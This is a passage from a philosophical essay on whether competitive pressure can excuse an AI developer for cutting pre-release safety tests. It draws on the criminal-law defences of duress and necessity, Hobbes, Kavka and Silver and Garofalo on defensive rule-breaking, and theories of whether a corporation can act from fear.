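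Some competitive pressure is more like an offer than a threat. Finkelstein points out that duress covers threats but not offers, so a destitute man who commits a crime in return for a well-paid job can't plead duress. A developer that cuts its tests to win a market it has never had is in a similar position, because it has given in to an attractive prospect, however painful it would be to miss out. Losing existing customers is more like suffering a threatened harm, so a chief executive who pleads pressure should separate the losses her company faced from the gains it would have missed.

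Her investors may come closer to threatening her than the rival does, for example by saying they will withdraw their money unless revenue doubles by March. But English courts require the threat to be aimed at the particular crime. The Crown Prosecution Service describes *R v Cole*, in which a loan shark threatened a borrower and his girlfriend with serious violence, and the borrower robbed several building societies to repay him. The Court of Appeal refused the defence because the loan shark had demanded money without telling him to commit a crime to get it. Investors who demand revenue without asking for weaker tests are in a similar position to the loan shark, except that they do not threaten violence.

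However, nobody needs to make a demand if the danger comes from the situation. Traditional duress excludes dangers such as a menacing dog or a possible avalanche, but Finkelstein thinks it is arbitrary to sort defences by the source of the threat. English judges have dealt with such cases through a defence called duress of circumstances. In *R v Conway*, the Court of Appeal held that a man accused of reckless driving could use this defence if he drove as he did to avoid death or serious injury to himself or someone else. In *R v Martin*, it said the jury should ask whether the defendant acted as he did because he reasonably believed, with good cause, that death or serious injury would otherwise follow, and if so, whether a sober person of reasonable firmness would have responded in the same way.

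A market could count as a situation in this sense, so the chief executive's claim of duress doesn't fail merely because nobody threatened her. But she would still need to point to a danger of death or serious injury.

### What the threat must put at risk

The Court of Appeal's *Dao & Ors v R* (2012) shows how firmly English judges hold to that limit. Three people whom police found in a working cannabis factory in London said they had come expecting a cleaning job and had been threatened and locked in. Lawyers for two of them argued that a threat of unlawful imprisonment should be enough for duress. The judges left the question open because the evidence was overwhelming either way, but they said they would be "strongly disinclined" to agree. They also treated it as settled that a threat to property is not enough. Judges this reluctant to accept a threat of imprisonment are unlikely to excuse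 a company because it would have lost six weeks of sales.

One of their reasons was that duress is easy to claim and hard to disprove. Once a defendant has produced some evidence of it, English prosecutors must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. One of the three, Muoi Thi Nguyen, told the police that someone had threatened her with a knife, and added only at her trial that they had threatened to kill her. The police had found her using a mobile phone in a kitchen stocked with food, and a key to the door was in the living area. A developer's critics also struggle to check its account of the pressure, since they can't see its finances. But they don't have to disprove that account beyond reasonable doubt, and can fairly reject the excuse if the company won't produce evidence.

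The judges also quoted Lord Simon's warning, from an earlier case, that courts might write a "charter for terrorists, gang-leaders and kidnappers". If threats excused crimes too easily, a gang leader could protect his men from punishment by threatening them. AI companies could excuse one another in a similar way without intending to. If a rival's launch were a good excuse for an early release, every early release would give the next developer an excuse too.

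LaFave and Scott, in a textbook Finkelstein cites, argue that duress should cover threats to destroy someone's property or reputation, as well as threats of death and serious injury. That would let the chief executive plead the loss of her customers. But LaFave and Scott think duress works because the defendant chose the lesser evil, so she would have to show that her company's losses were worse than the danger to the public. On the figures used earlier, dropping six weeks of tests adds 40 expected deaths a year.

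Australia's federal criminal code is more generous than English law. According to guidance from the Attorney-General's Department, the code replaces the old test of ordinary firmness with a requirement that the defendant reasonably believed in the threat and responded reasonably to it. The defence is also available for murder, unlike in English law. But she would still have to identify a threat and persuade a court that abandoning most of the tests was a reasonable response.

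### Time and other ways out

Lord Bingham said in *Hasan* that a defendant who doesn't expect the threatened harm to follow immediately, or almost immediately, can usually avoid the crime by going to the police or in some other way. The Crown Prosecution Service cites *R v Batchelor*, in which a judge refused to let the jury consider duress because the defendant could have gone to the police at any time over two and a half years. Finkelstein explains that courts care about immediacy because a distant threat may not be what made the defendant act, and because a defendant with more time is more likely to find another way out.

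American law varies on whether the threat must be imminent. New York's penal law requires actual force or the threat of "imminent" force, while the Model Penal Code omits the word "imminent". In LexPlug's *State v. Toscano*, a summary of a New Jersey case, the court abandons the old "gun at the head" standard because prolonged pressure can wear down a person's resistance and the police may not be able to help. The New Jersey approach would suit a developer worn down by a long race better than the English rule. But it relaxes only the timing requirement, and the coercer must still use or threaten force.

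In the eight-week case the rival's launch is imminent, but the harm to the company isn't, because customers would leave over weeks or months. Even the small developer imagined earlier, which would run out of money within a month, would have time to look for a loan, sell part of the business or offer customers early access under supervision. Courts expect people to use the options they have. Finkelstein cites a Virginia court that barred a doctor from claiming that she had written false prescriptions under duress, because she had passed up a reasonable opportunity to escape.

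The Supreme Court of Canada applied a similar rule in *R. v. Perka, Nelson, Hines and Johnson* (1984). A ship carrying marijuana from Colombia to Alaska developed mechanical trouble in bad weather and ran aground while seeking shelter on the Canadian coast. The captain feared that it would capsize and ordered the crew to unload the cargo. Prosecutors charged them with importing the drug into Canada, and a jury acquitted them after they pleaded necessity. The Supreme Court upheld an order for a new trial because the trial judge had not told the jury to consider whether the crew had a reasonable legal alternative.

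Alexi, a legal research company, reproduces a passage that applies the limits from *Perka* to a person who carries an illegal weapon because they live in a high-crime neighbourhood. The neighbourhood doesn't excuse them, because necessity covers only clear and imminent peril. An AI developer with several strong competitors is more like that resident than like the ship's crew. Rivals are always about to launch something, and a danger that never goes away is a reason to plan or to ask the authorities to deal with it. If it counted as an emergency, the developer would always have an excuse.

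### The reasonably firm person

Courts compare the defendant with a person of reasonable firmness and allow for only a few of the defendant's characteristics. According to the Crown Prosecution Service, these may include age, sex, pregnancy, serious physical disability and recognised mental illness. Unusual susceptibility to pressure doesn't count unless it comes from such an illness. By the same reasoning, the chief executive can't lower the standard by showing that she or her board was unusually nervous about competitors.

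Other companies' behaviour is some evidence of whether a developer of reasonable firmness could have resisted the pressure. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2026 weaken a wealthy developer's claim of duress, though not the claim of one close to bankruptcy.

English judges also ask whether the response was proportionate. The Crown Prosecution Service quotes the Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen, who set three conditions for excusing an act. The person must have acted to avoid an "inevitable and irreparable evil" to himself or to people he was bound to protect, done no more than was reasonably necessary, and caused harm not disproportionate to the harm he avoided. Lost customers are not an irreparable evil, because a company can win them back, though bankruptcy might be one for its owners. The chief executive also cancelled all the remaining tests, when a shorter programme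 might have been enough.

On proportion, 40 expected deaths a year outweigh almost any reason she could give for protecting the company. The House of Lords held in *R v Howe* that duress is no defence to murder, and one judge observed that a reasonable man might consider an innocent person's life at least as valuable as his own. Releasing an under-tested model isn't murder, so the exclusion wouldn't apply to her. But if a man may not kill an innocent person to save his own life, it is hard to see why a company should be excused for putting many lives at risk to save its business.

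### Why duress is usually an excuse

*Can Corporations Experience Duress?* (Rich, 2018) describes duress as a hybrid of justification and excuse. If bank robbers kidnap a manager's child to make her open the vault, she is justified in opening it, because losing the bank's money is a lesser evil than losing the child. If a man helps the Nazi government produce a chemical for mass murder because he fears for his children, he does far more harm than he prevents, so he has no justification. A court may still excuse him, since it is unfair to demand superhuman courage. Rich notes that when a defendant did choose the lesser evil, the defence of necessity already covers the case, so duress adds nothing.

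So the chief executive needs to plead duress only if her release did more harm than it prevented, and then she has to explain why pressure should excuse her. Theorists disagree about why it should, and some of their explanations help her more than others.

Rich holds that duress excuses a person when her fear is so great that it overrides her usual moral reasoning. A man who said he felt no fear, but had concluded that his child's life was worth more than thousands of strangers' lives, should not be able to claim duress. Like Sliwa's account, this leaves little room to excuse a company that made its decision calmly, although Rich argues that companies can feel fear.

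On Finkelstein's view, people who act under duress are showing traits that others endorse, such as loyalty and prudence. This doesn't require a breakdown of reasoning, so it could excuse someone who gives in calmly, which makes it more promising for a company. The chief executive might say that she was loyal to her staff, whose jobs were at risk, and prudent with her investors' money. But unlike a father who gives in to a kidnapper, she makes her living from a business that can endanger strangers, and few people would endorse a kind of loyalty that disregards them.

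Another explanation for the duress excuse is that condemning the person would be hypocritical. Carolina Academic Press' *Understanding Criminal Law* (2022) quotes the Model Penal Code's official commentary, which calls it hypocritical to impose a standard that judges won't affirm they "should and could comply with". Hawaii adopted nearly the same rule, and the Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Commentary on §702-231* gives a simpler reason, a reluctance to condemn what most people would do in similar circumstances. The Hawaiian version is easier for a developer to satisfy, since most developers might well release early, but it is open to Duff's objection that common conduct doesn't settle what it is fair to demand. The Model Penal Code's commentary avoids that problem by including the word "should". Critics would have to be unwilling to say that they should have waited in the developer's place, and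 most of them could easily say it unless the company was close to collapse.

Canadian judges have explained necessity and duress through moral involuntariness, the idea that a person had no realistic choice even though he controlled his own movements. In *Perka v The Queen*, the smugglers' case, Justice Dickson wrote that the act is wrong but that punishing it would be unjust when the person had no other reasonable choice. He described such an act as "remorselessly compelled by normal human instincts". A developer that says "we had no choice" makes the same kind of claim. Hawaii's commentary rejects this description because a person who gives in to a threat has consciously decided to do so.

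Berger (2002), in *A Choice Among Values*, argues that necessity is a justification and that neither excuse nor moral involuntariness explains it. In *Emotions and the Veil of Voluntarism*, he adds that talk of involuntariness only describes how a person came to act, and so hides the moral judgement that a court has to make. An AI developer's claim that "we had no choice" hides the same judgement, although the test in *Perka* requires it, because a court must ask whether the alternatives were reasonable.

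Diana Young, in *Excuses and Intelligibility in Criminal Law*, thinks courts struggle with this question because they treat the will as separate from a person's circumstances. She writes that people who sympathise with an offender find labels such as "murderer" or "thief" too blunt, while people who don't sympathise prefer to apply the rules rigidly. This is a fair warning to critics who have never run a business, and they should learn how the release decision looked from inside the company before they judge it. They can understand the decision without excusing it, and they should make the same effort to sympathise with the people the model endangers.

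### The directors of IG Farben

After the Second World War, an American tribunal at Nuremberg tried the directors of IG Farben, a German chemical conglomerate. Rich writes that the company had used concentration camp prisoners as slave labour, tested poisons on them and built a factory next to Auschwitz. It held the patent on Zyklon B, the pesticide the Nazis used in their gas chambers, and was a major owner of the firm that supplied much of it to the camps. The directors said they had feared the Nazis would harm them and their families if they refused to cooperate. The tribunal found this fear reasonable and accepted it as an excuse for most of the crimes charged. It called the defence "necessity", but Rich treats it as equivalent to what common-law countries now call duress.

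Duress did not excuse the directors for the factory beside Auschwitz. Rich writes that they built there to make the most efficient use of the camp's slave labour, and it is hard to describe a choice made for efficiency as obedience to a threat. Even people living under a murderous government had to show that they did each particular thing out of fear to be excused for it.

Nothing an AI company has done under competitive pressure compares with these crimes, and no competitor's actions compare with the threats the directors faced. The directors' successful plea concerned harm to themselves and their families, so it offers little support to an executive who feared only for her business. The tribunal also judged each of the directors' decisions separately. In the eight-week case, a rival's launch might explain why the company hurried, but not why it dropped its tests for dangerous behaviour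 and kept its testers busy polishing the launch demonstration.

### Why economic duress doesn't help

Contract law's doctrine of economic duress sounds much closer to what a company faces. It lets a party undo an agreement if the other side's illegitimate commercial pressure caused it to agree and it had no practical alternative. Suppose a developer has a contract to rent computing power at a fixed price, and halfway through a training run the supplier threatens to cut it off unless it agrees to pay double. If the developer agrees because it can't find another supplier in time, it may later be able to escape the new price and recover the extra money.

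Economic duress doesn't require a threat of death or serious injury, and it covers harms like lost business. But suppose a supplier uses a threat to force a price rise on an AI developer, the developer cuts its safety tests to save money, and its model then harms someone. The developer's complaint is against the supplier, and the victim had no part in the threat. Undoing the price rise would not help the victim, or show that the developer was entitled to save money by putting the victim at risk.

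Duress in contract law doesn't apply to the eight-week case, because the chief executive made no agreement with her rival that could be undone. Launching a competing product is also ordinary commercial pressure, and contract law would make little sense if every deal made under competition could be challenged.

The doctrine of economic duress can even weaken a developer's excuse. A large customer might threaten to break an existing contract unless the chief executive signs a new one promising release within two weeks. If that is duress, she may be free to challenge the new contract, so she can't simply say that it bound her to release. Whether she could challenge it in time would depend on how quickly the courts acted and what the customer could do meanwhile. Her lawyers' advice from those two weeks would be useful evidence.

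### Threats that would pass

Suppose kidnappers take the chief executive's son and threaten to kill him within the hour unless her company releases the model, and she has no safe way to alert the police. The kidnappers demand the specific act she commits, the threat is of immediate death, and she has no safe alternative. Many reasonably firm parents would give in, and most people would excuse her even though the release was wrong.

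The excuse would last only as long as the threat. If the danger from the model, forty expected deaths a year, were spread evenly, releasing it for one day would add about 0.11 expected deaths. If the company kept selling the model after her son was safe, it would need another defence for doing so. The case is harder if users can download the model and keep it, because she would then be weighing the full risk against one life. Rich says that duress would not excuse someone who shot ten other children to save his own. Creating a risk is not the same as shooting someone, but the number of expected deaths must matter at some point.

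A government might threaten to imprison her unless she released the model. In England, the *Dao* judges' provisional view suggests that this wouldn't be enough without a threat of death or serious injury, but it would depend on the government. The judges also discussed *R v Steane*, in which a defendant had broadcast for Germany during the war and said he did so after beatings and to save his wife and children from a concentration camp. They said that a threat of imprisonment in such a camp can't be separated from a threat of death or serious injury. A threat to confiscate the company would fail because it is a threat to property.

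Competitive pressure could amount to duress only if a company's financial collapse would put people in physical danger. Suppose hospitals rely on a developer's existing model to run their emergency departments, and the company will run out of money tomorrow and have to switch off its servers. The only available investor will pay tonight, but only if the company releases its new model before its rival does. The Crown Prosecution Service says that a threat may concern anyone for whose safety the defendant would reasonably regard himself as responsible, and the patients might qualify. The chief executive would have to show that neither the hospitals, the hosting company nor the government could keep the servers running for a few more days. She could do no more than was reasonably necessary, so if the investor would accept a release to a hundred supervised customers, she would have no excuse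 for releasing the model to everyone.

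## Does an insecure market excuse companies?

Courts do not treat a permanent danger as an emergency, but some business ethicists think constant danger can itself be an excuse. Duress covers a person who reacts to a particular threat, but a company in a competitive market is insecure all the time, even in a good year. These ethicists argue that if nothing protects a company from ruin, it may be unfair to blame it for protecting itself, even if no rival has threatened it.

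### Pressure when nobody makes a threat

Philosophers disagree about whether circumstances alone can force someone to act. The libertarian Robert Nozick thought that when other people's actions limit someone's options, whether the person chooses voluntarily depends on whether those people had a right to act as they did. A worker who must choose between a badly paid job and no job takes the job voluntarily if every employer has acted within its rights. By that reasoning, the chief executive in the eight-week case also acts voluntarily, because her rival has a right to launch a model.

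Olsaretti (1998), in *Freedom, Force and Choice*, argues that definitions of this kind, which build rights into the meaning of "voluntary", lie behind libertarian defences of unrestricted markets. In *The Concept of Voluntariness* (2008), she proposes instead that a choice is not voluntary if someone makes it because she has no acceptable alternative, judged by an objective standard of well-being rather than her own preferences. It doesn't matter who removed the alternatives, or whether anyone did. Olsaretti compares a man who hands over his money at gunpoint with a worker who accepts any wage because he would otherwise be unemployed. In a hostile review, *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable*, de Jasay complains that her kind of forcing happens "without anyone having to do any forcing". That is accurate, but people also use "forced" when no person did the forcing, as when a storm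 forces a captain to throw his cargo overboard.

Jill Fisher makes a similar point about medical research. Poor Americans without health insurance sometimes join clinical trials because that is the easiest way to get treatment or an income. No researcher has threatened them. In *Structural Coercion and the Power of Social and Economic Context*, Fisher (2013) uses "structural coercion" to describe how social and economic conditions compel people to enrol. *Structural coercion in the context of community engagement in global health research* traces the term to the anthropologist Paul Farmer, who called social arrangements that injure people "structural violence". In a passage quoted in *The ‘empty choice’*, Fisher adds that people may join a trial to escape a danger they already face.

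Other writers on research ethics use the word "coercion" more narrowly. Hawkins and Emanuel (2005), in *Clarifying confusions about coercion*, think that most worries about coercion in research are actually about something else, and that people should avoid the term unless it clearly fits. *Distinguishing appropriate from inappropriate conditions on research participation* considers a desperate patient who accepts a trial's conditions because he has no other hope of treatment, and argues that choices made in unwelcome circumstances can still be voluntary.

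The chief executive gains little whichever side is right. Fisher's patients risk their own health, and Olsaretti asks when people should have to bear the consequences of their own choices. If a worker had no acceptable alternative, that is a reason not to leave him to face the consequences alone. But the chief executive's release puts strangers at risk, so she needs a further argument that insecurity can excuse harming other people.

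### Hobbes's excuse

Silver and Garofalo find such an argument in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). They take two parties to be in a state of nature if neither has authority over the other and no third party has authority over both. The state of nature is a relation between particular parties, so soldiers in a civil war are in it with the enemy but not with their own side. An authority ends it by setting rules, settling disputes and enforcing its decisions, which makes people generally secure from one another.

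Hobbes thought that moral rules, which he called laws of nature, always bind people in conscience but do not always bind their conduct. People must always want everyone to follow the rules, and must follow them whenever they safely can, but they need not do so if it would make them "prey to others". This exemption can apply before anyone has broken a rule. A lack of assurance is enough, because people often can't tell in advance whether they will lose a little or everything by trusting someone.

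The excuse covers only vital interests, which for Hobbes included more than staying alive. Silver and Garofalo interpret them as whatever a person needs for a life worth living. Someone who breaks a rule merely to get ahead, or to avoid looking like a sucker, has no excuse. Hobbes also thought that a person must keep an agreement once the other side has done its part. If the chief executive and her rival had agreed to test for eight weeks each, and the rival had done so, she couldn't use Hobbes to excuse stopping at two.

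From this Silver and Garofalo derive two conditions for an excuse:

- (a) The agent has no assurance that others will follow the norms that protect it from them.
- (b) Breaking a norm is necessary to avoid a setback that would leave the agent unlikely to be able to satisfy its vital interests.

One defense of the excuse appeals to fairness, since it seems excessive to demand that anyone follow the rules at serious risk to themselves when others may not. Another uses Sliwa's idea that an excuse blocks the inference we would usually make from a wrong act to a bad attitude. A company that had to cut its tests to survive may have wanted to do the right thing and been ashamed that it didn't.

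This is a weak use of Sliwa's view. On that view, wanting to do right is not enough, and a board that calmly votes to drop the tests has no excuse. The argument from fairness is stronger and doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind.

### Why a regulated market may still be insecure

Companies have a common authority over them. Governments enforce contracts, protect patents and prosecute fraud, and they would prosecute a company that blew up a rival's factory. Silver and Garofalo reply that this does not make companies secure. When a company goes bankrupt after losing a price war, nobody prosecutes the winner, and many regulations exist to make competition fiercer. They compare the market to a government-run fight to the death, staged for an audience, in which the organisers forbid the contestants to team up, a rule that makes none of them safer.

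They also don't think a company can rely on rules that its competitors lobbied for, or on being the only seller of a specialised product, since it may lose its customers to a newcomer or an invention. But they exclude monopolies, companies that have bent regulation in their own favour, and companies that governments actively protect.

The comparison with the arena is least convincing about who gets hurt, because the contestants kill one another, while a developer that skips its safety tests endangers people outside the competition. Silver and Garofalo's own account, which treats the state of nature as a relation between particular parties, strengthens this objection. A developer may have no protection from its rivals, but it is subject to the same government as the people its model might harm, and they are not trying to destroy it. Fear of its rivals therefore doesn't obviously excuse it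 for endangering the public, just as a soldier's fear of the enemy doesn't obviously excuse him for robbing villagers on his own side.

They could answer that an excuse depends on how much complying would burden the agent, regardless of whom the norm protects. They do apply their excuse to pollution, whose victims are mostly outside the industry. But neither of their conditions depends on how much harm the victims suffer, so a company could meet both no matter how many people it endangered.

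Condition (a) also changes when Hobbes's argument is applied to the market. Hobbes worried about people who break the rules, but the threats Silver and Garofalo have in mind include a rival launching a better product after finishing its tests, which breaks no rules. This makes the excuse much broader, because the chief executive could plead insecurity even if every other developer had behaved perfectly.

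### Defensive and offensive violations

Gregory Kavka had already tried to limit the Hobbesian defence. *When Two 'Wrongs' Make a Right* (1983) treats much of morality as a system of mutual restraint that benefits everyone, but in which people who don't cheat lose out to those who do. Kavka thinks it is wrong to break a rule to gain an advantage over people who are keeping the rules (an "offensive" violation), but often permissible to break one to avoid the disadvantage of keeping it while others don't (a "defensive" violation). He is therefore mainly offering a justification.

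In Kavka's simplest example, two rivals are stuck in a lift, each pointing a loaded gun at the other. This would normally be wrong, but each may keep his gun up as long as the other does. Kavka also imagines a manufacturer who has staked his life's work, and the jobs of many loyal staff, on a foreign contract. New officials demand a bribe, his competitors will pay it, and refusing would do nothing to reduce corruption. Kavka thinks it is permissible for the manufacturer to pay.

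Kavka attaches four restrictions, and the eight-week release has trouble with all of them.

1. No authority effectively enforces the rule. What counts is whether the law really stops cheats, not what it says on paper.
2. The company is vulnerable enough for its competitors to destroy it. A dominant or diversified company usually isn't.
3. The vital interests of its owners or employees depend on its survival. Kavka denies that a company has any significant right to survive for its own sake.
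4. The interests at stake for the violator outweigh the harm to bystanders and to competitors who still keep the rule, together with the unfairness to those competitors.

Kavka illustrates the last restriction by filling the lift with children who might die in a shoot-out, which makes it highly debatable whether either man may keep his gun up. He also uses the restriction to question the defence offered by Carl Kotchian, president of the aircraft maker Lockheed, who authorised payments to Japanese officials to sell its TriStar airliner and argued that competitors would have paid if Lockheed hadn't. Some of the officials lost their posts when the bribes became public, and Kavka suggests that Lockheed might have achieved the same result by refusing to pay and exposing the demand early. Kotchian overlooked this option when he argued as if he could only pay or quietly lose the sale, and a developer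 that says it had to match a careless rival may be overlooking it too.

A defensive violator also harms competitors who still keep the rule, because it takes business from them as well as from the cheats. If two of the chief executive's competitors are still testing for eight weeks, her early release wins some of their customers. She is then free-riding on their restraint while complaining that someone else lacks it. Each new free-rider makes it harder for the rest to hold out. Kavka therefore gives industry leaders a special responsibility to keep the rules, since others are more likely to copy them.

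He allows a narrow excuse in a footnote. If the violator has a lot at stake and the harm to others only just outweighs it, the act is wrong, but people may excuse it or reduce the punishment. Leaving aside any unfairness to competitors, suppose a fair judge thought a company's collapse was as bad as five deaths. A violation with four expected deaths would be permissible, and one with six might be excusable. A release that adds 40 expected deaths a year, the figure used for the eight-week case, would be neither.

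### Heath's objection

In a 2018 criticism of Kavka, which Silver and Garofalo quote, Heath argues that the only difference between defensive and offensive violations "lies in what is going through your mind". Everybody in a race sees their own violations as defensive and everyone else's as offensive. So the distinction doesn't settle who is to blame, and it may make matters worse by leaving every competitor feeling entitled to break the rule.

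The difficulty grows if the excuse follows Hobbes more closely than Kavka did. Kavka's defensive violator responds to people who are already breaking the rule, but for Hobbes it is enough that they might. A company could then break the rule first and call this defence because it expected its rivals to do the same. In Kavka's footnotes, each man in the lift got his gun because a usually reliable source told him, mistakenly, that the other was out to kill him, and Kavka asks what either did wrong. Similarly, two developers could each hear a false rumour that the other was about to cut its tests, and both cut their own in good faith. On the earlier figures, the public would then face 80 more expected deaths a year.

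Heath is right that competitors are poor judges of their own motives. But his objection is much stronger against the distinction between defence and offence than against Kavka's restrictions. An accountant can estimate whether a company was vulnerable to destruction without knowing its chief executive's motives, and a safety researcher can estimate the danger to bystanders. A company that sincerely believed it was defending itself could still fail both tests. Heath's own remedy is to excuse a company only if it lobbied for rules that would have removed the pressure.

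### Net competitive disadvantage

Silver and Garofalo respond to Heath by basing the excuse on a company's position in the market instead of its motive. They take the idea of competitive advantage from business strategy, where it refers to things like a strong position in an industry or resources that rivals find hard to copy. A competitive disadvantage is more than the lack of an advantage. They propose that a company has an excuse if it had to break a norm to avoid a disadvantage that threatened its vital interests.

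The excuse applies only if the company would face a substantial net disadvantage, so a company that would still be ahead overall must absorb the loss. The test is what reasonable managers in the same position would have recognised, not how threatened the company's managers felt. Silver and Garofalo give the analogy of an engineer who fails to check a meter that any reasonable engineer would have checked. If reasonable managers would have seen a less unethical strategy that also avoided the disadvantage, the company has no excuse. The company has to make this case itself, but it need only show that it was reasonable to expect the violation to work.

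They accept that refraining from one act of pollution will hardly ever ruin a company, but a policy of staying clean while its competitors pollute may. Similarly, they think a company can rarely use competition as an excuse for refusing a single payment or a short period of help in a crisis, but a duty that costs it money every year may become too burdensome.

Testing every model properly needn't put a company further behind with each release, though a chief executive could argue that it does. A company that tests each model for six weeks longer than its rivals, and works on the next one in the meantime, is always about six weeks late. That is a real disadvantage, but a company with a good product can often live with it.

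The proposal still blurs being at a competitive disadvantage with being in danger. Silver and Garofalo write that a competitive disadvantage threatens a company's vital interests, but plenty of companies spend decades as the second or fifth largest in their industry, at a disadvantage but in no danger. They also say that the excuse rests on vital interests, whether or not the idea of competitive advantage holds up to academic criticism. So it makes more sense to treat a disadvantage as evidence of a threat to the company, which critics still have to check, than as an excuse in its own right.

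### Excusing the company that goes first

Silver and Garofalo find it intuitive to excuse a company for being the first to adopt an unethical strategy if its industry gives a demonstrated advantage to whoever moves first, because waiting would put the company at a disadvantage. The company would still have to show that nothing better would have worked.

Suppose everyone in the earlier industry, where ten developers all test for eight weeks, knows that the first to launch a new kind of model will win most of the market. The first developer to cut its tests can't say that everybody does it, and under Kavka's distinction its violation looks offensive rather than defensive, but Silver and Garofalo might excuse it. Any of the other nine could have used the same excuse to cut its own tests the day before.

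All ten would still be wrong to cut their tests. But if developers know that critics will accept the excuse, each has less reason to trust the others to keep testing. Condition (a) requires this lack of assurance, so accepting the excuse makes it easier to claim. Silver and Garofalo point out that companies would still be subject to the law and have to compensate victims, and that the employees who carry out a policy can't use the company's excuse. However, compensation is a poor safeguard against a disaster that costs more than the company owns.

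Their own limits rule out more of these cases than they mention. A company can often launch first without skipping tests, by starting earlier or hiring more testers. The advantage gained by skipping tests may also vanish once rivals respond. If two developers plan to launch in week eight and one secretly moves its launch to week two, it hopes for a six-week lead. If the other notices and launches in week three, the lead is one week and there are two under-tested models on the market. Reasonable managers would expect rivals to copy this tactic, since it only requires cancelling some tests.

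The first company's remaining argument is that a rival was about to cut its own tests anyway. Under the reasonable-management standard, the company would need evidence of this, such as a dated launch announcement that left the rival no time for eight weeks of testing. A general belief that competitors can't be trusted would not be enough, since every company in the industry could always hold it.

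### A market leader and a company running out of money

Suppose the chief executive in the eight-week case runs the market leader. Her company has half of all customers, an older model that still sells well, and enough cash for three years. Her staff estimate that the company would lose 4 per cent of its customers by waiting six weeks. She has no Hobbesian excuse, because the company would still be ahead after the loss. The company also fails Kavka's requirement of vulnerability, and as the leader it has a special responsibility not to set a bad example.

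She might reply that AI is unusual because a better model speeds up research on its successor, so a six-week lead could grow until nobody can catch up. If so, even a rich company might have something vital at stake. But she would have to show that reasonable managers would have expected this in her case, for instance from records of whether earlier short leads had grown or faded.

Silver and Garofalo allow that a company's vital interests may depend on its purpose. A developer that tells the public it exists to make AI safe would damage one of its vital interests by dropping safety tests, even if it gained customers.

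Now suppose she runs a company with $20 million in the bank that spends $5 million a month. It will close in four months unless sales improve. Waiting six weeks would use up about $7 million and leave a little over two and a half months to find customers, after the rival has had the first chance to sign them. Her finance staff reasonably expect that the company would fail if it waited, so the threat is real, and she can document it.

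Necessity is harder to show. If she cut spending to $3.5 million a month on the day she heard about the rival, she could finish the tests and still have more than four months to sell the model. That might mean laying people off, and it wouldn't stop the rival from launching first, so it might not save the company. But she should be able to show that she considered it. She could also sell the business to a larger company. Whether a sale would set back the company's vital interests depends on whether its survival matters morally in itself, which many philosophers deny. Kavka would look at the vital interests of the people involved. Engineers who could find new jobs within weeks have little at stake, but a founder who has mortgaged her home has more.

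If she can show that nothing else would have worked, she seems to meet both of Silver and Garofalo's conditions, although the release adds 40 expected deaths a year. I think this is a reason to add Kavka's comparison of harms to their excuse. They defend the excuse by saying that some demands are excessive, but whether a demand is excessive depends partly on what other people stand to lose if nobody makes it. Asking a company to close is a lot to ask, but it isn't excessive when the alternative is exposing strangers to that much risk. Silver and Garofalo cite an American estimate that half of new businesses do not survive their first five years. If being close to failure excused seriously endangering the public, many young companies would have the excuse at some point, and they are often the ones least able to pay for the damage.

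The failing company has a much better case if the missing tests matter less. Suppose dropping them adds 0.001 percentage points to the yearly chance of the same disaster instead of 0.4, or one expected death in ten years. Most people would hesitate to condemn a company that took that risk as its only way to survive, though it would still have broken its promise. It would also have to run the tests as soon as it had the money, because Hobbes releases people from acting on a rule only while following it is unsafe.

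## Can a company be excused at all?

People who make allowances for someone who did wrong out of fear are usually thinking of a human being. They know what terror feels like and doubt they would have done better. In the eight-week case, though, the plea will probably come in the company's name. If a company can't be afraid, or if nobody wrongs it by letting it fail, it may have no claim to this kind of leniency.

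### How a company can act

Philosophers call an organisation a group agent if it has aims, decisions and duties distinct from those of its members. In Peter French's version of this idea, a company's agency lies in its "Corporate Internal Decision Structure", the procedures through which it reaches decisions. As Rich (2016) explains in *The Moral Agency of Corporations and its Implications for Criminal Law Theory*, an employee's act also counts as the company's when she follows those procedures. For example, a company has released a model if its release committee approves the model and an engineer uploads it, but an engineer who secretly gives a copy to a friend has acted alone.

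Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group's view can differ from the view of every member. Suppose a developer's rules allow an early release if the tests so far cover the worst dangers, the rival will launch within a month, and the company could withdraw the model quickly. Each of its three directors thinks a different one of these conditions is unmet, so all three oppose the release. But if the board votes on each condition separately, each passes two to one, and the company will release a model that no director thinks it should.

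Collins, in *'The Government Should be Ashamed'*, adds that organisations can do things that unorganised people can't. A crowd of doctors couldn't reliably run Britain's National Health Service without a structure for making decisions together, so they have no duty to run it, but the state can have one. Similarly, no single engineer controls the computers, staff and budget needed for eight weeks of tests on a large AI model, so no engineer has a duty to run them, but the company can have one.

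Silver and Garofalo describe some scholars who regard a company as a legal fiction, and others who treat its name as shorthand for its shareholders or employees. On either view, only the people involved can be excused.

### Rich on companies that act from fear

Rich argues that companies can act from fear as well as from beliefs and plans. A company has no brain, and its beliefs depend on what its members think. She says that its emotions depend on its members in the same way. To make this plausible, she adapts List and Pettit's voting argument. Three people run a website about things they love, and they count as loving something if it makes them happy, they miss it when it's gone, and they wish it well. Each of them meets a different two of these conditions for a film actor, so none of them loves him. But two of the three meet each condition, so the group does love him under its rule of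 voting on each condition separately.

According to Rich, an emotion usually becomes a company's own by affecting what the company does. Suppose a board spends its whole marketing budget on one television advertisement mocking a competitor that embarrassed the company, when spending the money another way would have earned more. Anger explains that decision, so the anger is the company's. If the directors are angry but spend the money sensibly, the anger is only theirs.

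Guns Ltd. is one of two imaginary arms dealers that illustrate when fear is strong enough to count as duress. Its five directors must decide whether to sell weapons to a criminal gang. Two plan to vote for the sale and three against it on ethical grounds. The night before the vote, the gang kidnaps the child of one of the three. That director changes his vote, and the sale passes three to two. The company would have refused without the kidnapping, but Rich denies that it acted under duress, because two of the three votes for the sale came from greed.

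At The Right Guns, only one of the five directors wants the sale. The gang kidnaps relatives of two others, who change their votes, and the sale is again approved three to two. Two of the three votes in favour came from fear, so Rich accepts that the company acted out of fear. She admits that a rule so close to counting heads is uncomfortable, but she applies the same test to individuals. If a woman has long wanted to take part in a robbery and is about to say yes, a friend's threat to stab her doesn't give her the defence of duress, because the threat wasn't her main reason for joining in.

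Even so, Rich would not excuse The Right Guns, for two reasons. First, two of its directors, whom nobody had threatened, voted against the sale but then went along with a crime they should have tried to stop, if necessary by breaking the board's own rules. A frightened individual has no calm colleagues who could overrule her. Second, people choose to set up companies, and the state gives companies privileges such as limited liability, which protects the owners from having to pay the company's debts. Rich thinks that people who create a powerful new agent on these terms take on extra responsibility for it, so the law can expect more firmness from a company than from a person.

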